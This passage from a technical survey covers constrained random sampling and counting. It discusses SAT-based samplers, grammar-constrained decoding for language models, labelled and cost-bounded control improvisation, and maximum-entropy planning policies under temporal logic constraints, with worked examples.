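| UniSamp | above 0 | 0.3 | 5% | 19–100% |

UniSamp handled all 562 formulas in its tests within a one-hour time limit. An older method timed out on 544. It sets one variable at a time, choosing each value with probability proportional to the number of solutions that value leaves, as in the walk through an automaton. But it needs about two very accurate counts per variable, while UniSamp needs one rough count in total.

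### Sampling without a solver

Some formulas are easy enough to sample without a solver. *A sampling Lovász Local Lemma* (Achlioptas, 2026) gives a sampler for problems in which random values are unlikely to violate any given constraint and each constraint shares variables with few others. Let p be the largest probability that random values violate a constraint, and let Δ be the largest number of other constraints that any one constraint shares variables with. The condition is 4ep(Δ + 1)² ≤ 1, where e is about 2.718. With Δ = 10, p can be at most about 1/1,316, so a constraint that rules out a single combination of values must involve at least 11 variables. The toy rule has p = 1/4 and Δ = 1, which makes the left side about 10.9, far above the limit of 1.

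*Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that a sampler for certain random formulas runs in nearly quadratic time. The proof requires at least 2²⁰ variables in each constraint, so for now the result is theoretical.

Both samplers also have a weaker guarantee than UniGen's. They bound the *total variation distance*, which is the most that the probability of any set of solutions can differ from its value under uniform sampling. At a distance of 1%, a sampler may leave out 1% of the solutions. A tester who needs a positive λ therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

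### Testing computer chips

The established industrial use of constrained sampling is *constrained-random verification* of computer chips. Engineers specify the conditions that valid inputs to a circuit must meet, such as that no write request arrives during a reset. A constraint solver generates random inputs that meet these conditions, a simulator runs the design on them, and any output that differs from the expected one reveals a bug. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi describe this as the predominant way to check the function of complex digital designs. They argue for uniform sampling because engineers don't know where the bugs are, so every valid input is as likely as any other to expose one.

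The UniGen experiments used public formulas, some derived from circuits, since companies rarely publish their constraints. The results therefore don't show how well UniGen would handle a commercial chip. Chakraborty, Fremont and colleagues (2015) write in *On Parallel Scalable Uniform SAT Witness Generator* that most techniques for generating chip inputs sacrifice either uniformity or speed.

Their improved sampler, UniGen2, takes several solutions from each cell, whereas UniGen keeps only one so that its samples are independent. Solutions from the same cell are not independent, but *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015) reports a proof that UniGen2 needs significantly fewer solver calls to be equally effective at finding bugs. Python programmers can use a later version, UniGen3, through PySAT's *UniGen almost-uniform sampler*. Approximate counters are also useful in chip design. *Algebraic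 Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) mentions counting the inputs that expose a fault and the keys of a locked circuit that agree with its observed behavior.

Software testers often use a simpler method, rejection sampling. Ziat and Pépin (2025) note that tools modeled on QuickCheck, a program that tests software on random inputs, usually rely on it. Scenic, a language for describing random test scenes, does too.

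### Improvisers from approximate samplers

An exact improviser needs the sizes of I, the set of valid traces, and A, the subset that also has the soft property. Estimates of these sizes can give the wrong answer about feasibility when it depends on a small difference. Fremont and colleagues' approximate improviser avoids counting. It draws an almost uniform sample from A with probability 1 − ε and from all of I with probability ε. Every trace is valid and has the soft property with probability at least 1 − ε, so only the randomness constraint is relaxed.

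In the toy case with ε = ρ = 1/4 and λ = 1/8, even perfectly uniform samplers give each trace in A probability 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.3, and give 010 and 100 probability 0.05 each. An exact improviser would give each trace in A 0.25 and the other two 0.125 each. In general, no trace has a probability above ρ(1 + ε)(1 + τ) or below ελ/(1 + τ). With ε = 1/4 and τ = 0.3, the upper bound rises to 1.625ρ and the lower bound falls to 0.19λ. The guarantee assumes that the original problem is feasible, which the procedure doesn't check. Solver-based counting and sampling also made the robot-planning experiments of Gittis, Vin and Fremont possible.

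### Nondeterministic automata and grammars

Checking whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts any trace is easy, so approximate counting need not be as hard as it is for formulas. The goal is a *fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme* (FPRAS), a randomized algorithm that estimates a count to within any chosen tolerance, with any chosen confidence, in polynomial time and without a solver. For more than two decades, the best algorithm for automata took slightly more than polynomial time. *#NFA admits an FPRAS* gave the first polynomial-time algorithm in 2019, but it was far too slow to use. *A faster FPRAS for #NFA* (2023) and then Meel and de Colnet greatly reduced the running time. The table shows how the running time grows for traces of length n and an automaton with s states, leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of the tolerance.

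| Work | Running time | With n = s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *#NFA admits an FPRAS* | n¹⁷s¹⁷ | 10⁶⁸ |
| *A faster FPRAS for #NFA* | n¹⁰s² + n⁶s³ | 10²⁴ |
| Meel and de Colnet | n²s³ | 10¹⁰ |

The fastest of these algorithms works through the trace one position at a time. For each state, it stores random samples of the strings that lead there, keeping each string with a known probability. If that probability is 1/1,000 and a sample contains 20 strings, about 20,000 strings lead to the state. The algorithm extends the stored strings by one symbol to get the samples for the next position.

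A string that reaches a state along several paths could enter the sample several times. To prevent this, the algorithm ranks the possible previous states and accepts the string only from the highest-ranked one that the string can reach before its last symbol. In the automaton that accepts every trace containing a 1, the trace 111 therefore counts once instead of three times.

In *FastNFA*, Heissl, Huynh and colleagues made this algorithm practical. With smaller constants, which the proof allowed, and other changes, FastNFA solved more than ten times as many test problems in 300 seconds as a direct implementation. They also ran the original algorithm on 298 random automata and compared its estimates with exact counts. The guarantee allowed estimates from 20% to 180% of the true count, but every estimate was between 93% and 101%.

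In *Approximate Counting for Symbolic Automata*, Meel, Mathur and de Colnet (2026) extend the method to automata whose transitions carry conditions such as "is a digit". If the symbols are 64-bit numbers, listing such a transition's symbols individually could take up to 2⁶⁴ entries. They also checked the core of the correctness proof by computer. They leave open whether the algorithm's stored samples can also yield an efficient almost-uniform sampler.

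*#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* provides a counter and an almost-uniform sampler for context-free grammars, including ambiguous ones. A sampler can use a counter to choose each symbol in proportion to the approximate number of ways to complete the string after it. *From Alternation to FPRAS* (2025) extends the count to all strings up to a maximum length by adding the estimates for each length. For logs that can list independent events in any order, *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* provides a counter and an almost-uniform sampler that treat all orderings of the same behavior as one, although each sample requires a number of counts proportional to the length of the trace.

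Approximately counting the traces that satisfy two grammars at once remains hard. Such a trace can encode the solution of a tile puzzle, and deciding whether a tile puzzle has a solution of limited length is *NP-complete*, which means as hard as deciding whether a formula has a solution. An approximate count would reveal whether the puzzle has such a solution, so an FPRAS for the overlap of two grammars is as unlikely as one for formulas.

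### Language models held to a grammar

Language models can also generate test inputs, such as scripts for a database. A model gives each possible next *token*, usually a word or part of a word, a probability that depends on the text so far. Test inputs that break the format are of little use, so the output has to follow a grammar or some other rule. The usual target is the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs, which sets the probability of every invalid output to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. This target has no bounds λ and ρ, so if one valid output has a very high probability, even a perfect sampler will produce it repeatedly.

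The most common method, *grammar-constrained decoding*, blocks every token that would make a valid output impossible, so every finished output is valid. But Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, warn that some runs may never finish, for example because the model keeps opening brackets. Blocking also distorts the probabilities of the valid outputs.

Suppose a model's first token is *a* with probability 0.9 or *b* with probability 0.1, and the only valid outputs are *ax* and *by*. After *a*, the model chooses *x* with probability 0.01, and after *b* it always chooses *y*. Without constraints, it produces *ax* with probability 0.009 and *by* with probability 0.1, so *ax* should make up 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, of valid outputs. Blocking tokens that can't lead to a valid output doesn't exclude *a* as the first token, because *ax* is valid, so *a*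 still comes first 90% of the time. Every token except *x* is then blocked, so the method produces *ax* 90% of the time.

Choosing uniformly among legal symbols had the same fault. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with five-bit strings, where a string that starts with 1 may contain only 1s. There are 17 valid strings, so a model that treats all strings alike should produce each valid one with probability 1/17. Blocking illegal symbols gives 11111 a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/32.

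*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct rule, which is to multiply the model's probability for a token by the chance that the output will be valid after that token, then divide by the chance that it would be valid before the token is chosen. For a, this gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.109, or about 8%. The rule generalizes the walk through an automaton by replacing the number of completions with the chance of a valid ending. But that chance depends on every possible continuation, and an ordinary language model has no small set of states for which the chances could be stored in a table.

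Diffusion language models are an exception, because they predict many positions at once. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) combines these predictions with a finite automaton. The algorithm samples the automaton's state at an intermediate position, then repeats this within the parts on either side until only single tokens remain. The paper proves that the result exactly follows the correct distribution for each round of predictions.

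### Repairing the distribution

For ordinary models, rejection sampling is exact but inefficient. The example with ax and by takes about nine attempts per valid output, and Parys and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of attempts are valid in many structured domains. Several methods try to sample from the correct distribution with less computation.

*Grammar-aligned decoding* aims to sample from the target distribution itself. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes an algorithm for this called ASAp, which keeps an estimate of each partial output's chance of ending validly. All the estimates start at 1, so at first the algorithm only blocks tokens, and its first output is still ax 90% of the time. Once it has tried a, it finds that only x can follow and lowers the estimate for a to 0.01. From then on it chooses a with the correct probability of 8%.

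*Sequential Monte Carlo* builds many outputs in parallel and corrects their proportions along the way. With 1,000 partial outputs, about 900 start with a and 100 with b. At the next step, each output gets a weight equal to the total probability of the unblocked tokens, which is 0.01 after a and 1 after b. The weights add up to 9 for the outputs starting with a and 100 for those starting with b, so drawing outputs in proportion to their weights picks ax about 8% of the time. With a single output, reweighting has no effect, and the method is the same as blocking.

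*Markov chain Monte Carlo* starts from one valid output and repeatedly proposes replacing it with another. Suppose blocking generates the proposed replacements. The standard acceptance rule then always accepts a move from ax to by but accepts the reverse move only one time in a hundred. In the long run, this chain is at ax 8% of the time. But if it starts from a sample generated by blocking, the probability of ax is still 34% after ten steps and falls to 8.5% only after about fifty.

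These three methods produce only valid outputs and approach the correct distribution as the number of samples, parallel outputs or steps grows. Parys and colleagues object that none of them has a principled stopping rule. In a real problem, where nobody knows the correct probabilities, a user can't tell whether ten steps or fifty are enough.

Their own method, *constrained adaptive rejection sampling* or CARS, is exact from the first accepted output. It starts like ordinary rejection sampling, with nothing blocked. At each position of an attempt, it records every token that would make the output invalid and removes the probability of those continuations from later attempts. In the example, a first attempt that begins with `a` will almost certainly fail. CARS then records that only `x` can follow `a`, which lowers the probability of `a` to 8%, and no later attempt fails. Unlike ASAp, it discards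 the failed attempt instead of replacing the wrong token with `x`, so its early outputs aren't biased.

CARS needs a fast way to check whether a partial output can still become valid, which is possible for grammars. If the check is unavailable at some position, the method stays exact but rules out fewer invalid outputs. Parys and colleagues tested it on tasks that included writing test files for the database program SQLite, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In some cases, an older form of adaptive rejection, which records only the failure itself, still rejected more than 99% of attempts after 1,000 samples. CARS reduced the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, which means roughly 3 to 20 attempts per valid output. Its test inputs were more diverse than those from blocking and covered more of the tested programs than those from the approximate methods.

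## Choosing what should vary: labels and costs

Bounding the probability of each trace doesn't ensure variety in the feature a user cares about. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* gives the example of a patrolling robot that must cross one of two rooms, with a million paths through the larger room and a thousand through the smaller one. If the robot picks a path uniformly at random, it enters the smaller room once in 1,001 patrols on average. The choice of path has 19.9 bits of entropy, but the choice of room has only 0.01 bits, and someone trying to avoid the robot cares only about the room.

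No choice of λ and ρ fixes this, because bounds on trace probabilities can permit an even split between the rooms but can't require one. An even split gives each path through the smaller room a probability of 1/2,000 and each path through the larger one 1/2,000,000. Any bounds loose enough to allow both values also allow the uniform distribution, which gives every path a probability of 1/1,001,000.

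Several soft constraints, one for each room, could require an even split between the rooms, but the general method for combining j soft constraints has to handle up to 2ʲ groups of traces. *Labelled Control Improvisation* (Vin and Fremont, 2021) avoids this growth by giving every trace exactly one *label* for the feature meant to vary. Ten labels divide the traces into ten groups, whereas ten soft constraints can divide them into 1,024. In the patrol example, the label is the room. An even split raises the entropy of the room to 1 bit but lowers the entropy of the path to 15.9 bits, so the robot's choice of room becomes harder to predict even though its full path becomes easier to predict.

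### Bounds on labels, traces and average cost

Gittis, Vin and Fremont combine labels with costs in a problem called *labelled quantitative control improvisation*. The user supplies a hard specification, a function that assigns each trace a label and another that assigns it a cost. The improviser's distribution must meet four conditions:

- Hard constraint: every trace lies in I.
- Cost: the average cost is at most C.
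- Labels: each label has a probability between α and β.
- Traces within a label: among the traces with a given label, each has a probability between γ and δ. These two bounds can differ from label to label.

The overall probability of a trace is the probability of its label times the probability of the trace given that label. So if γ and δ are the same for all labels, the conditions imply the ordinary bounds λ = αγ and ρ = βδ.

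Earlier versions of control improvisation could limit cost only through a threshold, such as "at most 5 with probability at least 0.9". A path that costs 6 then counts the same as one that costs 100,000. A bound on the average cost accounts for how large each cost is, but still allows an occasional very high-cost path. A designer who can't accept such paths can exclude them with the hard constraint.

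The same conditions suit a fuzz tester that generates network traffic. Gittis, Vin and Fremont describe five systems that communicate over TCP. One label covers traces in which the connections end cleanly, and the other covers failures and timeouts. A connection can fail in many more ways than it can end cleanly, so uniform sampling would mostly test failures. The cost is the length of the trace, because shorter traces let the fuzzer run more tests in the same time.

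### The greedy construction

To decide whether an improviser exists, it is enough to find the lowest-cost distribution that meets the other three conditions and compare its average cost with C. Gittis, Vin and Fremont build this distribution in two stages. Within each label, they give every trace the minimum probability, γ, then use the remaining probability to raise the lowest-cost trace to δ before moving on to the next. They then do the same across labels, giving each the minimum, α, and raising the label with the lowest average cost towards β first.

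In the paper's example, the traces are the seven three-bit strings that contain at least one 1. The cost of a string is its value as a binary number, so 110 has cost 6. Its label is "odd" or "even", depending on the number of 1s. Each label must have a probability of at least 0.2, and each string must have a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 given its label.

For the odd label, the four strings start with probability 0.1 each, which leaves 0.6. The lowest-cost string, 001, gets 0.4 more, which brings it to its maximum of 0.5. The next lowest, 010, gets the remaining 0.2. The average cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.2. The same procedure gives the even label an average cost of 4.1. The even label therefore gets its minimum probability of 0.2 and the odd label gets 0.8, for an overall average cost of 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.2 × 4.1 = 2.58.

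| Trace | Label | Cost | Probability within label | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | odd | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 010 | odd | 2 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 100 | odd | 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 111 | odd | 7 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 011 | even | 3 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 101 | even | 5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 110 | even | 6 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

No other distribution has a lower average cost. If, within some label, a lower-cost trace has less than its maximum probability and a higher-cost trace has more than its minimum, shifting a little probability from the second to the first lowers the average without breaking any bound. Such a shift is possible for every distribution except the greedy one and those that tie with it. The same argument applies to the labels. The two stages can be optimized separately because the overall average is the sum of each label's probability times its average cost, and lowering the average within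 one label doesn't affect any other probability.

An improviser therefore exists exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The number of labels is between 1/β and 1/α.
2. For every label, the number of valid traces is between 1/δ and 1/γ.
3. The greedy distribution has an average cost of at most C.

The construction also lets us calculate how much requiring variety raises the average. If the even label must have probability at least p, for any p up to 1, the lowest possible average is 2.2 + 1.9p. Making the labels equally likely would raise it from 2.58 to 3.15.

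### Automata and formulas

Traces with the same label and cost are interchangeable, so an algorithm can count them as a group and assign a probability to the whole group. The improviser then picks a group and samples uniformly from it, as in ordinary control improvisation.

With deterministic automata, this takes polynomial time if the final state determines the cost. If the costs add up along the way, as travel times do, the automaton also has to track the running total. If a path enters at most 31 cells, each with a cost of at most 9, its total is at most 279. Measuring the same costs in thousandths raises the limit to 279,000 and makes the automaton about a thousand times as large. The running time therefore depends on the size of the numbers as well as the size of the automata.

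For logical formulas, exact counting is too hard, and there can be exponentially many different costs. The approximate version of the algorithm groups costs into buckets whose limits grow by a constant factor. With a factor of 1.2, costs from 1 to 137 fit into 27 buckets. An approximate counter estimates the number of traces in each bucket for each label. The algorithm then applies the greedy construction to these estimates, with some allowance for error.

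The resulting improviser satisfies the hard constraint and the label bounds exactly. Its average cost may exceed C by up to a chosen percentage, and the probability of a trace within its label may fall outside the bounds γ and δ by up to a chosen factor. Unlike the approximate improviser for unlabelled problems, this one can report that a problem is infeasible, with a confidence set by the user. It needs separate counts for every label, so it works only if there are few labels.

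### Maximizing entropy

Choosing γ and δ for every label is tedious, but leaving them out can remove almost all variety. Suppose each of two labels has one trace with cost 1 and a thousand with cost 2. The labels must be equally likely, and the average cost may be at most 1.5. An improviser that produces only the two cost-1 traces, with equal probability, satisfies these constraints but has just 1 bit of entropy.

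The maximum-entropy version of the problem drops the bounds γ and δ, and the goal is to find the highest-entropy distribution that meets the remaining constraints. Here, that distribution gives each of the four groups a probability of 1/4 and has an entropy of about 7 bits. Within a group, entropy is highest when all traces are equally likely, so only the group probabilities are unknown. A standard convex optimization method finds them to any desired accuracy.

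However, high entropy does not guarantee that every trace is unlikely. In this example, each of the two low-cost traces has a probability of 1/4. A cap of δ = 1/10 would reduce each probability to at most 1/20, but it would also raise the lowest possible average cost to 1.9, above the limit of 1.5. A designer who needs a cap on each trace has to state it and accept a higher average cost.

### The delivery robot

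Gittis, Vin and Fremont tested the algorithms on a robot that moves north, south, east or west on a grid. It must visit every drop-off point, recharge at one of three stations, avoid impassable cells and finish at a given cell. A river divides the map, with one low-cost bridge and two high-cost fords. Recharging leaves the robot vulnerable for a long time, so the label is the station it uses. The robot had to use each station with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and no path could have a probability above 1/100,000.

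The 6×6 map had about 10⁷ valid paths with costs between 8 and 39, and the average cost could be at most 30. The 7×7 map had about 10⁹ valid paths with costs between 38 and 137, and the average cost could be at most 50. The experiments ran on a 64-core machine.

| Map | Algorithm | Time to build the improviser | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | exact | 444 minutes | at most 1 ms |
| 6×6 | approximate | 20–24 minutes | about 20 s |
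| 7×7 | exact | over 24 hours (stopped) | – |
| 7×7 | approximate | 39–43 minutes | about 20 s |
| 8×8 | either | over 24 hours (stopped) | – |

The exact algorithm failed on the 7×7 map because its automata approached 10¹⁰ states. On the 6×6 map, it took about seven hours longer to build an improviser but then produced paths at least 20,000 times as fast. For a user who draws paths one at a time, it is faster overall after about 1,300 paths.

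The approximate algorithm is fast, but its guarantee is weak. Its strictest setting relaxed the cap on each path's probability by a factor of about 100, to 0.1%, and its loosest setting raised the cap to 10%. On the 6×6 map, the loosest setting saved less than four minutes over the strictest, so the strictest is clearly the better choice.

On the 6×6 map, the experiments also compared improvisers with and without labels. The lowest-cost improviser without labels had to spread its choices over at least 33,000 paths, yet it always recharged at the station near the main road. Its average cost was 8.7, close to the minimum of 8. The maximum-entropy improviser with labels used the three stations almost equally often, at an average cost of 21.4.

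This increase does not come from varying the station alone, because the two improvisers also had different goals. The first minimized cost, and the second maximized entropy while keeping the average cost at or below 30. Since 21.4 is well below 30, the limit had no effect, and the second improviser chose evenly among all the paths for each station, regardless of cost. Gittis, Vin and Fremont do not report the lowest average cost an improviser can achieve while varying the station, which a designer would need to know.

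They list several open problems, including a maximum-entropy version for formulas, exponentially many labels and infinite traces. Little theory has followed, and the list of theory papers on Fremont's website ends with the 2022 paper. *Control Improvisation for Deterministic Finite Tree Automata* (Bongers, 2025) extends the basic problem, without labels or costs, from sequences to tree-shaped outputs, such as XML documents. Most recent work on specifying what should vary comes from automated planning and software testing.

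### Who chooses the label

The algorithms accept any label function, and the theory provides no way to check whether it is the right one. If an opponent is watching the river crossing, varying the station may not help. The greedy construction makes a poor choice of labels worse because it removes all variety that the bounds don't require. On the robot's map, it would probably use the low-cost bridge whenever it could. Maximizing entropy only partly helps, since the two-room problem can recur within each label. If most of the paths for a station cross the bridge, choosing evenly among them makes the crossing predictable.

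A designer who is unsure which feature should vary can make the label a combination of features. Three stations and three crossings give nine labels. But if each label must have a probability of at least 10%, the robot must use each high-cost ford at least 30% of the time. Each added feature also multiplies the number of labels, and some combinations may be impossible. In the extreme case, every trace has its own label, which brings back the bounds on individual traces and the problem with the two rooms. A tester can guard against a poor choice of label at lower cost by making γ positive, which gives every valid trace a probability of at least αγ even if the label turns out to be irrelevant.

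In planning research, an expert on the application usually chooses what should vary. *Behaviour Planning (2024)* lets the expert describe plans by several features and counts two plans as different only if they differ in at least one feature. It also provides a library of features from earlier work. *From Stories to Cities to Games (2026)* uses the same approach to generate different narratives set in the world of Aladdin.

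*Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) expresses these features as temporal logic formulas. Its planner finds a plan, forbids that plan's combination of features and searches again, always within a cost limit. The paper compares this planner with a simpler version that only avoids repeating the same plan, asking each for ten plans per problem. On the 73 problems that both solved, the planner's ten plans contained 7.4 different feature combinations on average, against 2.7 for the simpler version. But it solved only 78 problems within the time limit, while the simpler version solved 179. It also doesn't assign probabilities to the plans it returns. Picking one at random would make the feature combinations equally likely, but each combination would usually have only one plan.

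Software testers must also choose how often each value of the feature should occur. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets a tester specify a feature and a target distribution, such as equal shares of trees of each height. The system then adjusts the probabilities inside an existing test generator to match the target as closely as it can. A tester with no target can instead maximize the entropy of the feature among valid inputs.

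They applied the entropy option to a generator of small programs, with the program's data type as the feature. Before tuning, 66% of the programs were invalid and 25% had the same simple type. After tuning, at most 0.5% were invalid, and no type made up more than 0.5%. Across their benchmarks, generators tuned for diversity and validity found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster. However, the system only makes invalid inputs rarer, so it doesn't enforce a hard constraint.

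The right target can be hard to guess even when the feature is relevant. Tjoa and colleagues found in one benchmark that smaller programs revealed bugs faster, although they note that testers commonly expect larger inputs to reveal more bugs.

### Distance instead of labels

A user who can't name a feature to vary might ask for traces that are far apart. *STLts-Div* (Jouve-Genty, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for engineers who want to check that a temporal logic formula means what they intended by looking at a handful of behaviors it allows. An optimization solver finds one valid trace, then repeatedly looks for the valid trace with the greatest total distance from the earlier ones. One measure of distance counts how often parts of the formula differ in truth value between two traces. Another adds up the differences in physical quantities such as position and speed.

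The researchers tried to generate eight traces for each of 13 driving and robot navigation problems. The solver can return several solutions by itself, but on three of the driving problems these were identical. With the measure based on physical differences, the method found eight clearly different traces for each of these three in under a minute. With the measure based on truth values, it took up to 42 minutes. No method solved the two navigation problems within the time limit. The evaluation scored diversity by physical distance, which favors the first measure because it maximizes nearly the same quantity.

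Abdelwahed and colleagues object that distance functions can't express which differences matter to a particular user. For example, two plans may use different actions to do essentially the same thing.

Maximizing distance also gives no control over probabilities and can leave out valid traces. For example, suppose the valid traces are {000, 001, 010, 100, 101}, distance is the number of places in which two strings differ, and the first output is 000. Each later output is the string with the greatest total distance from all earlier outputs. The second output is 101, at distance 2, and the third is 010, at total distance 4. The method then alternates between 101 and 010 forever. It never produces 001 or 100, and anyone who knows the method can predict every output after the first.

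Jouve-Genty and colleagues also offer a randomized variant that draws a random reference point each time and looks for the valid trace farthest from it. They prove that two reference points rarely coincide, but different reference points can lead to the same trace. In the toy set, 101 is the farthest string from both 000 and 010. The proof therefore doesn't establish a λ or a ρ for the traces.

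## Maximum-entropy policies under temporal logic constraints

Control improvisation assumes that the generator chooses every symbol of a trace. A drone in the wind chooses only its actions, and its route also depends on random gusts. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for this case. The user supplies a Markov decision process, a temporal logic rule and the probability with which the agent must satisfy the rule. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the method looks for the one whose paths have the highest entropy. A *path* is the sequence of states the agent passes through and, unlike a trace, may be infinite.

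### Visits times local entropy

The *local entropy* of a state is the entropy of the agent's next state when the agent is there. The entropy of the whole path is the sum, over all states, of the state's local entropy times the expected number of visits to it. The formula holds because uncertainty about successive steps adds up, and each visit to a state contributes the same amount however the agent got there.

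Suppose a drone at a dock can fly straight to its base or to a junction, from which it continues to the base over the river or over the woods. There is no wind, so there are three possible paths. If the drone chooses uniformly at both places, the dock contributes 1 bit of entropy. The junction contributes only 1/2 bit because the drone visits it half the time, so the total is 1.5 bits. If the drone instead flies to the junction with probability 2/3 and still chooses uniformly there, the dock contributes 0.92 bits and the junction 0.67. Each path then has probability 1/3, and the total is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three paths.

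Savas and colleagues show that uniform choice can be wrong, using an example with the same numbers. Counting completions would also give 2/3 here, but it isn't enough once there is wind, because an action no longer determines the next state.

The drone randomly picks each action only when it reaches a state, so no complete route exists for anyone to steal beforehand. It also doesn't need to remember how it got there. Savas and colleagues prove that policies based only on the current state can come as close to the highest possible entropy as any others.

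### When there is no best policy

Some problems have no maximum-entropy policy. Suppose a drone can either hover at the dock for another step or leave for its base, where it stays. The less likely it is to leave at each step, the longer it hovers on average and the higher the entropy of its path.

| Chance of leaving at each step | Expected steps at the dock | Entropy of the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.0 bits |
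| 1/10 | 10 | 4.7 bits |
| 1/100 | 100 | 8.1 bits |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 11.4 bits |
| 0 | never leaves | 0 bits |

The maximum entropy here is *unbounded*, meaning that for any given number of bits, some policy exceeds it, but no policy is best. The extra bits are also of doubtful value, because an observer knows exactly where the drone will go and is uncertain only about when.

The maximum total entropy is infinite if the agent can keep making random choices forever. For example, a drone that moves between two towers, deciding at each step whether to cross, has infinite entropy whether it crosses with probability 1/2 or 1/100, so maximizing total entropy doesn't favor either policy. The maximum is finite if the agent always ends up in states with only one possible next state, as on a mission that ends at a base and can't be drawn out indefinitely.

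The method determines which case applies by finding *end components*, sets of states where the agent can stay forever by choosing suitable actions. If a state in an end component has more than one possible next state under those actions, the maximum is infinite. If no state does, but the agent can leave one of the components, the maximum is unbounded. Otherwise it is finite. The check takes polynomial time.

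Robots can usually return to a place they have visited, so most motion-planning problems have an infinite or unbounded maximum entropy. Savas and colleagues therefore let the user either ask for any policy with at least a given entropy or limit the expected time before the mission ends to T steps. With T = 10 in the hovering example, the maximum-entropy policy leaves with probability 1/10 at each step and has 4.7 bits of entropy. The amount of randomness depends heavily on the user's choice of T.

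### A convex program

Searching directly over action probabilities is awkward, because changing the probabilities in one state changes the number of visits to many others. Savas and colleagues search over expected counts instead. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers determine two others:

- v(s), the expected number of visits to s, is the sum of x(s, a) over all actions a.
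- y(s, t), the expected number of moves from s to t, is the sum over all actions of x(s, a) times the probability that a leads from s to t.

For every state s the agent can leave, v(s) must equal the expected number of moves into s, plus 1 if s is the starting state. Subject to this constraint, the program maximizes the sum, over all pairs of states, of y(s, t) · log₂(v(s)/y(s, t)). Since y(s, t)/v(s) is the probability of moving from s to t, each state contributes its expected number of visits times its local entropy to the sum.

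The balance conditions are linear and the objective is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. Standard solvers can approximate it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Savas and colleagues prove that a special case of this problem is convex, contrary to what earlier researchers had claimed. Dividing x(s, a) by v(s) gives the policy. In the windless example, the counts at the dock are 2/3 for the junction and 1/3 for the base, and both counts at the junction are 1/3.

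Other requirements are easy to add if they are linear in the counts. The time limit requires the counts to add up to at most T. A limit on average cost requires the counts, each multiplied by the cost of its action, to add up to at most C.

### From a rule to a destination

Temporal logic rules, such as "always eventually return to the charger", can concern paths that never end. An automaton that accepts or rejects at the last symbol can't check such a rule, so the method translates the rule into a *Rabin automaton*, a deterministic automaton that keeps reading forever. In the simplest case, some states are marked good and others bad, and the automaton accepts a path if reading it makes the automaton enter good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often.

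The next step is to form the product of the Markov decision process and the automaton. Suppose a drone must visit a gate before it ends at its base. The automaton tracks whether the drone has visited the gate, so each location appears in the product twice, once with "gate visited" and once without. A policy that depends only on the current product state can then send the drone to the gate first and to the base afterwards. On the original map, the same policy has to remember only whether the drone has visited the gate.

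An end component of the product is *accepting* if it contains a good state and no bad one. The agent can satisfy the rule by reaching an accepting end component and staying there. The probability of reaching one is linear in the counts, so adding one inequality to the program keeps it at or above the required level. The rule is a hard constraint if that level is 1 and a soft constraint if it is 1 − ε.

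### The motion-planning experiments

Savas and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, a robot had to reach a target cell on a grid with probability 1 and avoid forbidden cells. It moved in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and slipped to each side with probability 0.15. The fastest policy took about 14 steps on average. The maximum-entropy policy followed only the shortest paths with T = 14, but with T = 60 it used many routes and visited much more of the grid. The product had 484 states, and each policy took two to three minutes to compute on a desktop computer.

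In the second problem, the robot never slipped. In the simplest version, it only had to reach a target. Harder versions added up to four checkpoints that it had to visit in a fixed order. Every version used T = 33, the least time in which the robot could complete the hardest one. Entropy fell as the number of checkpoints increased. The last two checkpoints forced the robot into an S-shaped route with little time for detours, and its path became much easier to predict.

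To measure predictability, they imagined an observer who knows the policy and asks yes-or-no questions about each move, such as "did it go north?", starting with the most likely. If the next state has probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the observer needs 1.5 questions on average. This measure is crude because any state with two possible successors takes one question, even if one of them has a probability of 99%. If a drone hovers for 100 steps on average, the observer would therefore need an average of 100 questions, although the drone's path has only 8.1 bits of entropy.

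The third problem was a randomly generated process with 200 states, in which no policy could reach the target safely with a probability above 0.75. The user could make the paths harder to predict by lowering the required probability. When it was set to 0.5, the observer needed about twice as many questions as with an older method that randomizes the agent's actions.

### Noise counts as entropy

Another older method in that comparison maximized the entropy of the agent's actions, and it never beat the new one. Savas and colleagues explain that the older method relies only on the agent's choices, while the new one also uses randomness in the environment. Whether using the environment's randomness is an advantage depends on what the opponent knows and wants.

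Suppose a drone can fly to its base or over a ridge, where the wind carries it to one of eight landing sites with equal probability. The entropy of the path is highest, at 3.17 bits, when the drone chooses the ridge with probability 8/9, because all nine outcomes are then equally likely. But the drone's choice contributes only 0.50 bits, and anyone who guesses "ridge" is right 89% of the time. The rest of the entropy comes from the wind, so an opponent who could forecast the wind accurately would face only 0.50 bits of uncertainty.

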